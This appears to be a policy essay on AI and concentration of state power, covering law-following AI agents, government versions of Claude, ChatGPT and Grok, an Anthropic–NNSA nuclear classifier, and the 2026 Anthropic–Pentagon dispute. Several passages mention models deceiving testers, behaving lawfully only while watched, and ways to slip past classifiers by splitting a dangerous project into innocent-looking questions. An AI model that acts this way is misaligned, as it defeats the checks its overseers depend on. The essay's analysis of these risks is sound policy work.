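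A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup attempt would also make it easier for AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize control and could not easily use people to oversee those systems. If so, a restriction that makes a coup more likely also makes losing control of AI more likely, so it does not simply trade one risk for the other.

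### AI that obeys the law

Most of these safeguards depend on outsiders who can intervene. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would operate inside a government's own systems. It concerns AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. The paper argues that the law should require these agents, especially in government, to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. An agent would still serve its user loyally within the law. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when a breach might get its user into trouble.

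Officials who break the law can be jailed or sued, but software cannot. The authors illustrate this with an imaginary prison. A warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the lack of it permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. But if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because the relevant statute covers only persons. The medical staff would not be liable either, because the agent had deceived them. If the state had strong legal immunity, the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

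O'Keefe and colleagues rely on current models' ability to read and reason about laws in ordinary language, whereas in older proposals programmers would translate a few legal rules into code. They want the law to bar agents from certain government roles until someone has demonstrated that the agents reliably obey it, just as it already keeps most convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces. Congress could, for instance, require agencies to run agents only on chips that block any agent without a certificate. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) also calls for this check before the government gives agents any power.

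One objection is that someone must decide what the law is, which O'Keefe and his co-authors list among their unanswered questions. An agent that relied on its own judgement might reach a bizarre legal conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. But many legal questions inside the executive branch never reach a court. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. Requiring agents to accept these interpretations would let a president remove the safeguard by declaring an order lawful, but allowing agents to reject them might intrude on the president's constitutional authority.

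Giving courts the final say concentrates power in a different way, because a single district judge might change the behaviour of every government agent at once. The authors suggest that a panel of randomly chosen district judges should hear such disputes first. Secrecy would weaken this remedy on classified networks, since judges cannot rule on an order that nobody brings before them.

Obeying the law also gives limited protection. An agent that followed only the law would have stopped observing some of the Biden administration's 2024 limits on national security AI as soon as President Trump withdrew them.

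A later response, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), finds legal precedents for giving duties to entities that are not full legal persons, but doubts that developers can make AI agents keep obeying the law. In tests, models have deceived people and broken explicit prohibitions, so an agent might appear to follow the law while someone is checking and stop when oversight weakens. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming that they agreed.

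### When would a single state holder be safer?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the state's own trustworthiness. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that fifty organisations hold a dangerous model. Each has a 0.1% chance every year of causing a catastrophe through misuse, and what happens at one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is

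1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

Giving the model to a single state instead is safer only if the state's yearly chance of catastrophic abuse is below 4.9%. The state could therefore be more than forty times as dangerous as any one of the fifty organisations and still be the safer choice.

Theft makes the test stricter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that thieves take the weights and spread them so widely that the original situation returns. Theft then adds 20% of 4.9%, or about 1 percentage point, to the danger from the state, and the break-even point falls to about 3.9%. This assumes the state remains just as dangerous after the theft. If its ability to abuse the model depended on nobody else having it, theft would replace that danger with the original one, and the break-even point would stay at 4.9%.

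The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Illustrative assumption | State's break-even chance of catastrophic abuse per year |
|---|---|
| Fifty independent holders, 0.1% each, no theft | 4.9% |
| The same, with a 20% chance of theft | 3.9% |
| Ten holders instead of fifty | 1.0% |
| Safeguards reduce each holder's chance to 0.01% | 0.5% |
| All fifty holders fail together or not at all | 0.1% |
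| State abuse does ten times as much harm | 0.5% |
| Wider access prevents other catastrophes worth 1 percentage point | 3.9% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on whether the organisations fail independently. If one newly discovered trick defeated the safeguards at all fifty, they might all fail in the same year. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be only 0.1%, and a state would have to be very trustworthy to improve on it. But fifty catastrophes would occur in that year, so the average number per year would still be 0.05. Independence therefore affects the decision if the first catastrophe does most of the damage, but not if each one adds the same amount.

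The calculation also treats every catastrophe as equally harmful. Hadshar and Davidson worry that concentrated power could lead to a permanent dictatorship, which might be far worse than a disaster that people recover from. The break-even point would fall to about 0.5% if state abuse were ten times as harmful as misuse by outsiders, and rise to about 49% if misuse by outsiders were ten times as harmful as state abuse, perhaps because it caused a pandemic.

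The basic version leaves out any benefit from defensive work by the fifty organisations. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a cure takes much longer to develop than a virus takes to spread. They say the same of power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave software flaws unrepaired for years. Software that receives frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. Wider access is therefore likely to help defenders more with ordinary software than with engineered viruses. If wider access reduced the annual risk of other catastrophes by 1 percentage point, the break-even point would be 3.9% without theft and 3.1% with it.

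Better safeguards can change the answer without any transfer to the state. If identity checks and the blocking of dangerous requests reduced each organisation's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.01%, the state would have to keep its chance below about 0.5% for a monopoly to reduce the risk. The state's chance may also change over time. Davidson and colleagues' argument implies that it rises as software replaces soldiers and officials, so a monopoly that reduced the risk at first could increase it a few years later.

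## 2025: models built for government customers

Most of the products that American developers launched for government in 2025 were public models with different hosting, security features or prices. Anthropic also changed how the model behaved for Claude Gov, and OpenAI and xAI offered to build custom models for national security. Outsiders know least about these customised models. None of the 2025 products gave the state the kind of monopoly that Aschenbrenner had forecast.

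### Four products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov on 28 January 2025. It differed from the public ChatGPT mainly in that each agency ran it in its own Microsoft cloud and managed security and privacy there. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) lists GPT-4o, then its flagship model, and many of the features it already sold to businesses. The usual usage policies applied. OpenAI hoped this arrangement would help agencies approve its tools for sensitive data sooner, and it was considering a move to Microsoft's classified clouds. Since 2024, more than 90,000 government users had sent over 18 million messages on ChatGPT, or about 200 each, for work such as translation, basic coding and administration.

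Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June, when agencies were already using it. Anthropic said it refused less often than its other models when handling classified information, understood intelligence and defence documents better, was more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreted complex cybersecurity data better. Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cited someone familiar with the product who said it could run in top-secret environments.

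OpenAI for Government, launched on 16 June, was a programme rather than a model. It brought ChatGPT Gov and the company's existing work with NASA, the Treasury, the national laboratories and others under one name. OpenAI (2025) also offered government customers, but not the public, custom models for national security "on a limited basis" and "insight into what's coming next" so that they could plan ahead.

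Elon Musk's company xAI followed on 14 July with a similar package built around its Grok models. Agencies could buy Grok 4, which was also available to the public, along with its search tools. xAI (2025) promised some customers tailored models for national security and science, engineers with security clearances, and versions for classified networks "soon". The announcement did not mention safety tests or limits on use. FedScoop noted that it came days after xAI had apologised for antisemitic output from Grok.

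### What outsiders can check about Claude Gov

Three of Anthropic's four changes improve the model's skills, and the fourth makes it refuse less often. The fourth may be harmless. A public model has some reason to refuse to help with a document marked secret, because the document may have been leaked, but intelligence analysts read such documents routinely. Anthropic could have reduced these refusals without making the model any more likely to help with a nerve agent.

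The risk is that the change affected more of the model's behaviour than Anthropic intended. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. Training a model to stop treating secrecy as a warning sign might therefore make it more compliant in general, and only tests on the finished model would show whether it had.

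Anthropic said that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as all its Claude models. It gave no results in the announcement, and did not name the public models it had developed Claude Gov from or say how much less often the Claude Gov models refused requests. A model that behaves differently can get different results on the same tests. To check Anthropic's claim, an outsider would need at least the refusal rates of the public and government versions on the same dangerous requests, and the results of tests for dangerous skills run after Anthropic customised the models. Anthropic could probably publish much of this without revealing anything about an agency's work, since the tests for its public models do not use secret documents.

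The constitution does not fill this gap. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. In the announcement, Anthropic argued that publishing it lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. But the preface limits the document to "mainline, general-access Claude models" and adds that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". It does not identify those models or the parts that do not fit. A company spokesperson said that models supplied to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution, and that Anthropic did not offer alternative constitutions to specialised customers "at this time".

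This exception affects the safeguards against coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Soldiers and intelligence officers are among the people best placed to attempt this, yet the published rule does not clearly cover the models they use. The spokesperson said government users still had to follow the usage policy, which forbids undermining democratic processes. But that policy does not make the model refuse an order, and Anthropic is unlikely to see a breach on a classified network.

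None of this shows that Claude Gov is less safe than the public models. Anthropic may have trained it on most of the same principles and tested it thoroughly, but the public has to rely on the company's own account, as it does with OpenAI and xAI for the custom models they offered.

### The Pentagon contracts

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" for warfighting, intelligence and business systems (CDAO, 2025). In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. The office was also making commercial models available through existing military software, including the Maven Smart System,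 which was later used in the war with Iran.

Anthropic's contract was a two-year prototype agreement, which avoids many of the usual procurement rules. The company agreed to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", as Anthropic put it, meaning models trained further on the Pentagon's own material. This training creates a more lasting difference from the public version than hosting does. Independent researchers outside the Pentagon are unlikely to get access to such a prototype because it could leak its training data.

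OpenAI had announced its contract a month earlier and emphasised administration. Its examples were health care for service members and their families, analysing programme and purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". The Pentagon described the contract more broadly, as covering prototypes for frontline warfighting as well as back-office work, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The two descriptions are compatible, but OpenAI's post alone gives a much milder picture of what the Pentagon was buying.

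OpenAI wrote that all uses had to comply with its usage policies, and Anthropic mentioned its "strict usage policies". So in mid-2025, at least two of the four companies were still saying publicly that they limited what the military could do with their models.

Having four suppliers made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company. It also matched the advice in *AI-enabled coups* to use more than one supplier for critical systems. Doing so protects against secret loyalties only if different models check one another. If each supplier's model runs a separate system, a compromised model could still do great damage in its own system.

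### Almost free for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies got the companies' ordinary business products at almost no cost. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The government's previous price had been $191 per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

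Six days later, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. In September xAI undercut both with a price of 42 cents per organisation until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). Google's price was 47 cents.

The introductory prices did not last at the two largest suppliers. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that now refers to AI as "super intelligence", showed in late November 2026 that agencies were paying OpenAI and Anthropic based on usage. OpenAI offered a 50% discount until December 2028, and Anthropic 40% until January 2029. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimated that its discounts would save the government $1 billion. If Anthropic calculated the saving from its normal prices, it expected agencies to pay about $1.5 billion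 after the discount. Around 500 federal, state and local organisations were using Claude by then, and use in federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year.

These offers may have reduced the concentration of power a little, because Anthropic's offer extended to Congress and the courts as well as the executive. But it did not include Claude Gov, so judges and most members of Congress gained no experience with the version that intelligence agencies were using. This distinction is easy to miss because Anthropic's service for agencies generally has a similar name, Claude for Government. That service receives models from the company's main line. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported that one of these, Fable 5.1, was available there in September 2026.

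### In the nuclear weapons laboratories

The Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories design and maintain the United States' nuclear weapons. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. In 2025, two of the three adopted frontier models in different ways.

Los Alamos put an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor chips and was then the 19th fastest in the world. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network early in 2025, and in August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine was running o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Researchers from all three laboratories could use the model. Their planned work included studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats.

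Because Venado was the laboratory's own machine, Los Alamos probably had physical custody of a copy of o3's weights, whereas most agencies used a model on a cloud company's servers. Encryption and contract terms may still have prevented staff from copying or retraining the model, but OpenAI could not cut off the service remotely.

OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025 and followed it with GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced the deployment. Weapons scientists therefore had a less capable model than the one in the public version of ChatGPT, but they could use it on data too sensitive for a public website. OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade using its models to develop weapons, and the scientists' work came close to that. The ageing of plutonium affects how long existing warheads remain reliable, and the deployment seems to have relied on a distinction between maintaining existing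 weapons and developing new ones.

In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's standard product for businesses, available to its entire staff. Anthropic put their number at about 10,000, which counts everyone with access, whether or not they used Claude. The laboratory had already held a pilot and a March event at which about 3,200 staff tried the model. Its teams used Claude for research on fusion and new materials, and to analyse data from a centre that tracks nuclear, chemical and biological releases into the atmosphere. The product's security features, such as audit logs and role-based access controls, were ones that commercial customers such as banks might also buy.

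This reliance became a problem after relations with Anthropic worsened and President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and the health department among those affected.

### How secret knowledge produced a public safeguard

Anthropic's other project with the NNSA protected the public without restricting anyone's access to Claude. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping to build a nuclear weapon needs to know which questions are dangerous, but much of that knowledge is classified. Government experts have the knowledge but cannot read users' private conversations with the model.

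Anthropic and NNSA began working together in April 2024. For a year, NNSA staff tested Claude in a secure environment by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. They used what they learned to write a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a low enough level of classification to share with Anthropic.

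Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it without real conversations, they generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, from examples the NNSA supplied. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels and suggested improvements, and the two sides repeated the process.

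Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. If the test used the 300 or so prompts that FedScoop mentioned, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would have had about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80, so the absence of false positives is weaker evidence than it looks.

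Real conversations are also overwhelmingly harmless. If, for example, one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every dangerous conversation it caught. When Anthropic began using the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

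The results are encouraging but come from the developer and its partner. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test, because publishing the list of warning signs would help people avoid showing them. The list may also omit the most sensitive signs, since it contains only what the NNSA could share. A determined expert might also split a project into questions that each look innocent.

Still, this is the clearest case in 2025 of a government partnership that reduced the danger from public use. In the earlier formula, the classifier lowers *p*, the chance that a malicious user succeeds, without changing *N*, the number of users. The government contributed knowledge that no company had, and did not need exclusive use of a model to do it. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That would extend the benefit to models the NNSA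 had never tested.

The NNSA was a customer as well as an adviser. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the agency and Anthropic had also spent over a year working out how to use Claude safely in top-secret settings. This dual role gave the NNSA a practical reason to understand the model well, but also exposed safety work to commercial and political disputes. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying, after President Trump's order, that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The order concerned the government's use of Claude, but the public could have lost a safeguard as a result.

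### Britain, France and China

Other governments had less power over the leading developers, nearly all of which were American. Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July. These were statements of intent to explore uses in public services, not purchases, and the OpenAI memorandum included defence and security among the possible areas. Britain had more influence through its AI Security Institute, whose staff test some frontier models before release. This arrangement is closer to the American nuclear partnership than to Claude Gov, because the state contributes expertise and the public still gets the model.

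In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a leading AI developer based in Paris that publishes the weights of many of its models. All branches of the armed forces could use Mistral's models and services, which the ministry would run on infrastructure under French control. The models were generally less capable than the best American ones, but no foreign company or government could switch them off.

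The Chinese military also turned to domestic models. ChatBIT had been based on Meta's Llama, but in 2025 the People's Liberation Army could download strong Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen of the army's procurement notices that year mentioned DeepSeek. In February, the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model to drive itself on combat-support missions. These notices and the Norinco display indicate what the army wants, but they are poor evidence of what it has in service.

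DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the army does not have exclusive access to the underlying model. Foreign researchers and criminals can download the same version and look for weaknesses in it. They cannot examine anything the army has added, such as further training on military data or connections to sensors and weapons. Rival governments likewise cannot examine what Anthropic changed to make Claude Gov, and they cannot download the underlying model either.

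## January to September 2026: the dispute over who limits military use

When Anthropic and OpenAI signed their Pentagon contracts in mid-2025, both said that their usage policies would apply. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up its restrictions and accept a contract term that let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the emails and public statements that followed.

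The two sides were close on most military uses. By January 2026, the policy covering Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They disagreed mainly about whether a supplier should be able to forbid a use that the law allows.

### The case for each side

On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

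This is a serious argument about democracy. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's policies. A company can also rewrite its rules whenever it likes, as OpenAI did in January 2024. If every supplier set its own limits, officers would have to know which model was behind each tool and what its developer had forbidden. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) stresses a practical problem, the uncertainty commanders face when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court.

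The Pentagon could point to two episodes. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, the arrangement would have been unworkable in combat. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The second episode is weaker evidence, because Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

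Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous weapons because of reliability. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet do this work dependably, and that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. This position resembles that of a manufacturer declining to certify a product for a dangerous use, which is not usually seen as an attempt to control military decisions.

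Anthropic objected to surveillance on the grounds that existing law had not anticipated AI. An agency could lawfully buy location records or browsing histories covering millions of people, but until recently it had too few analysts to read most of them. A model could read them all and compile a profile of each person, although no legislature had decided to permit that. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

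Better models weaken the objection about reliability, which Amodei limited to "today's technology", but strengthen the objection about surveillance, because they can infer more from the same lawful data.

Congress moves slowly and often does not know what a classified programme is doing, which weakens the reply the Pentagon could make that Congress should close any gap in the law. O'Keefe and colleagues also noted that many legal questions inside the executive branch never reach a court. An "all lawful purposes" term therefore leaves the limits largely to the customer's own lawyers.

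Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that was true, Anthropic's two clauses would have restricted the military little in the short term, and the Pentagon was mainly defending its authority to decide. But authority it did not plan to use in February could still matter later, under different officials or with better models.

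### From a contract dispute to a ban

Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and nobody disputed its right to choose one. Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

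Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to their military work.

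Agencies complied within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff had helped build Claude's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon contract.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon to put models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than these red lines.

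The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing of such systems in realistic conditions. The ban on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that existing rules already reserve for a person.

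For intelligence work, the original contract required the handling of private information to comply with:

- the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches;
- the National Security Act of 1947;
- the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978;
- Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies;
- Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

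It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities". A separate sentence barred domestic law enforcement except as allowed by the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of the military as police) and other law. Neither restriction clearly went beyond what the law already required.

The amendments OpenAI announced on 2 March went further. They state that the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This addresses much of Anthropic's concern about lawfully acquired data. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out accidental collection, which Anthropic had also raised. The new clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it forbids only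 surveillance that is already illegal.

OpenAI added that the Pentagon had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a new agreement. That promise does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published.

OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at the time, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing them. The published extracts support this most clearly for Directive 3000.09, which they cite by date. Elsewhere they refer to "applicable" law and to whatever Pentagon policy requires, which a court could take to mean the rules in force when the Pentagon uses the model. The difference became important in June, when Trump ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons.

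The agreement relies on technical safeguards as well as legal language. OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud and does not let the Pentagon install them on "edge devices" such as drones. It runs its own safety systems, including classifiers it can update, and has not agreed to supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

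OpenAI says cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the device itself. This is only partly convincing, because a drone with a reliable radio link could receive targeting decisions from a distant server without any person approving them. Cloud hosting does rule out a weapon that must keep working when the enemy jams its link, and the need to operate under jamming is one of the main military reasons for making weapons autonomous.

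### How a supplier can enforce a limit

The two companies used different methods to enforce their limits, and each method has different weaknesses on a classified network.

| Method | What it can detect on a classified network | Who can remove or defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Nothing by itself; someone has to report a breach | Both parties by agreement, often under pressure from the customer |
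| Usage policy | Nothing by itself | The developer, by rewriting it, or both parties through a contract term that overrides it |
| Trained refusal | Requests that look forbidden from their content, though the developer learns nothing about them | The developer, in a new version, or anyone able to retrain the model |
| Classifier run by the developer | Suspicious requests and patterns, if cleared staff can see the results | The developer, or whoever controls the network it runs on |
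| Control of hosting | Where the model runs, how heavily it is used and perhaps which systems connect to it | The company that operates the servers, or the agency if it obtains its own copy |
| Cleared engineers | The purpose of projects that they work on | The government, by withdrawing clearance or access, or the developer, by reassigning them |
| Termination | Nothing; it is a response to a breach found in another way | The developer, by choosing not to use it, or the government, if it can compel supply |

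Anthropic relied mainly on the contract and its usage policy to limit military use. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model, which nobody in the San Francisco case disputed. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything.

Trained refusals function without monitoring, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reason to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. Reducing refusals for such a customer makes sense, but limits on use then depend more on the contract.

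A classifier could find more, but the disputed uses would be hard for it to identify. For example, an analyst might ask a model to find everyone who regularly meets the owner of a certain phone. The request may be lawful if the records come from a foreign military base and forbidden if they come from Chicago, but the classifier's input may be only a list of numbers. Likewise, a request to identify vehicles in an image looks the same whether an officer will review the answer or a weapon will act on it immediately.

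Cleared engineers could supply the missing context, but only for the projects the government lets them see. Secrecy rules might also prevent an engineer who noticed a breach from describing it to OpenAI executives who lack clearance. The engineer could report it to a government inspector, but the company might never learn enough to end the contract.

Control of hosting can be incomplete because another company may own the servers, as Amazon did when Claude first became available on classified networks.

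OpenAI said it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. But Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a supplier might not be free to stop, at least during a war. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

### Did OpenAI's terms protect more?

OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, "including Anthropic's". It was probably right about the number of safeguards. The San Francisco court's findings support OpenAI's criticism that other developers relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI would have some chance of finding out if a military unit secretly broke the rules, while Anthropic would have had almost none.

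However, Anthropic's terms were stricter on lawful uses. Suppose the Pentagon changed its policy to let a swarm of drones choose human targets without approval. Anthropic's clause would still have prohibited Claude from controlling the swarm. Unless a court accepted that the contract still held the Pentagon to the old policy, OpenAI's weapons clause would no longer apply and only the technical safeguards would remain. The dispute with Anthropic was about this kind of case, in which the government acts legally but the supplier thinks the use is dangerous.

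The claim that OpenAI's agreement protects better overall is therefore unproven. Its surveillance clause is a real commitment on purchased data, and its monitoring could deter individual wrongdoers. But OpenAI has not published results showing how well its classifiers recognise forbidden uses on a classified network. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He offered no measurements either, and he had an obvious interest in criticising a rival that had just taken over business from his company.

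OpenAI's terms allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. It is unclear from the published extracts whether OpenAI would have to change a classifier that blocked a lawful operation. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

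### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 of the US military code allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines this risk more broadly, covering "any person" and adding the words "otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

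Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that the military would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also cited Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses and its statements to the press.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had dropped its main technical argument. Anthropic cannot reach or alter a deployed copy of Claude, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each replacement before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

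Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was hostile in the press. The government's other actions did not suggest fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government was also discussing how to use Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from the public in April.

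Lin's order also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure, and that the company should have had a hearing before the government acted. The law allowed a designation only if no less drastic measure was reasonably available, but the record did not describe any that Hegseth had considered. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. She struck down the designation and also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

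In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

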